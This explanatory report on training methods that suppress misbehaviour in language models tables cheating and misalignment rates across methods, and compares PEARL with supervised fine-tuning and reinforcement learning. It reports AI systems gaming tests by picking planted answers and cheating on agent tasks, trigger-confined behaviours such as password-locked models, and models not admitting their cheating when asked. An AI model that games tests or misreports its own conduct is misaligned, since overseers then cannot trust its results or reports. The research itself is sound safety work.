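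The cheating rate is the share of questions that a model gets right without the hint but answers with the planted option when the hint is there. Accuracy is measured on questions without hints, and the figures for the suppression methods are averages over three runs.

| Model | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
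| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 56.8% | 4.7% | 47.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning after warm-up | 7.2% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

Plain reinforcement learning failed on Qwen3-4B because the model's samples varied too little. The cheating version answered only 9.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so many groups of four samples probably contained no right answer to reinforce. Doing one round of supervised training first fixed this but lowered accuracy. Gradient ascent seems to have nearly eliminated cheating in the same model, but only because it broke the model, which then answered just 0.7% of hinted questions correctly.

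The test had 200 questions, and only those that a model got right without the hint counted toward its cheating rate. So for GPT-OSS-20B, 2.0% is two or three questions per run, and 5.9% is about seven. A test of this size can show that a common behavior has become uncommon, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in a million.

### Whether the suppression lasts

He and colleagues then trained the repaired models further, either on the original cheating examples or on 6,000 unrelated math and programming solutions. The table shows the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

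| Method | Before further training | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Prefix-SFT reached 35.4% after 2,000 cheating examples, no better than ordinary supervised training. Bad beginnings alone therefore don't explain PEARL's advantage. The model also seems to benefit from practicing its own ways of recovering instead of copying a fixed one.

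On Qwen3-4B, the effect of supervised fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL's under training on cheating examples. Both models cheated about 7.5% of the time after 500 examples, but after 2,000 the supervised model cheated much less. The supervised examples directly targeted the hints, which He and colleagues think is the reason. After the unrelated training, the rates were similar, at 4.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% for PEARL.

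PEARL had a clearer advantage on the broad-trigger model, which has no cue to target. The researchers used 500 general requests for advice, with safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-4o-mini scored the model's replies. Reinforcement learning and PEARL both followed a supervised warm-up. Before suppression, 29.5% of the model's answers to eight test questions were misaligned. The table shows the misalignment rates after suppression and after the researchers retrained the models on insecure code.

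| Model | Before further training | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 | After 18,000, on 48 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

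The insecure code misaligned the PEARL model far less than it did the original model, which had never misbehaved. PEARL therefore did more than undo the earlier misalignment. Few answers were also rated misaligned when other language models were the judges, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini alone. Training on unrelated math and code didn't bring the misalignment back with any of the methods tested.

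The warm-up accounts for some of plain reinforcement learning's poor result. Without it, plain reinforcement learning reduced misalignment to 0.25% and PEARL reduced it to 0.13%. PEARL also uses three times as many samples per prompt as plain reinforcement learning with the same group size. When both drew 24 samples per prompt, the misalignment rate after 18,000 insecure-code examples was 1.5% for plain reinforcement learning and 0.12% for PEARL, or about 12 misaligned answers out of 800 compared with one.

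PEARL also preserved most of the model's ability. The repaired broad-trigger model answered 53.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without hints, compared with 55.2% for the original model.

PEARL needs a supply of bad replies. He et al. used models that misbehaved often, so 50 samples per prompt were enough. For a behavior that occurs once in a million replies, 50 samples would almost certainly include no examples of it. A second sampler like the one in RePULSe might supply the beginnings of bad replies, but neither group tested that combination. PEARL also needs a judge that recognizes the behavior, and subtle behaviors are harder to recognize.

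### Prompts that nobody tested

Even with a filter, 29.5% of the broad-trigger model's draft answers to the test questions would be misaligned. Training on 500 other prompts reduced that rate. The improvement spread beyond the training prompts, which included neither the test questions nor the 48 additional questions.

Training may remove a behavior only on the kinds of prompts the developer checks. Suppose a model gives bad advice in 10% of its replies in both English and Korean, and training on English prompts lowers the English rate to 0.01%. The Korean rate may fall just as far or stay at 10%, and an English test gives the same result in both cases. Qi and colleagues studied a real example, a chat model that looked safe on ordinary requests but often gave harmful answers when its reply already began with five tokens of one. Password-locked models show that training can confine a behavior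 to prompts that contain a particular password.

Selection carries less of this risk because a developer can switch the filter off and rerun the old test, and the model will misbehave as often as before. After training, prompts that used to reveal the behavior may no longer do so, even if other prompts still would. The developer therefore needs test prompts that differ from the training prompts in topic, wording and form.

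He and colleagues ran one such check on 30 hinted questions. In the cheating model, 33% of the correct final answers followed reasoning that pointed to the planted option. That share was at most 7% after each of the suppression methods, and about zero with PEARL. Training apparently changed the reasoning as well as the final letter, although 30 questions is a small sample.

Asking a model about its behavior is not a reliable check. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about cheating they had attempted during its tests, the models didn't consistently acknowledge it, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

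### Whether newer models fail less often

Some evidence suggests that newer models recover better from bad beginnings. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the start of a misaligned course of action and measured how often they declined to continue it. GPT-5.2 declined about 94% of the time, and the older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. Release date predicted the result better than size did. For example, Claude 4.5 Haiku declined more often than the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Angell and colleagues tested five small open models, and the most recent, Olmo-3-7B, also did best.

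Results on cheating are mixed. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's results from 475 runs per model on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. These differences are small enough to be chance, so they show no clear improvement across releases. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluator METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had previously evaluated.

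The newest models vary widely in how often they cheat, so a recent model isn't necessarily well behaved. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios and lists a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports Gray Swan's figures for two others, 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even 0.8% is far above the one-in-a-million failure rates that matter in a large deployment, and these tests are too small to show whether such rare failures have become rarer.

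The cause of the improvements isn't known. *Prefill Awareness* suggests that Haiku's advantage probably comes from more recent safety training, but didn't test this. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI as finding that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", but this doesn't identify any one technique. Developers can change the data, scorers, safety training and model size at once between releases, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of one change.
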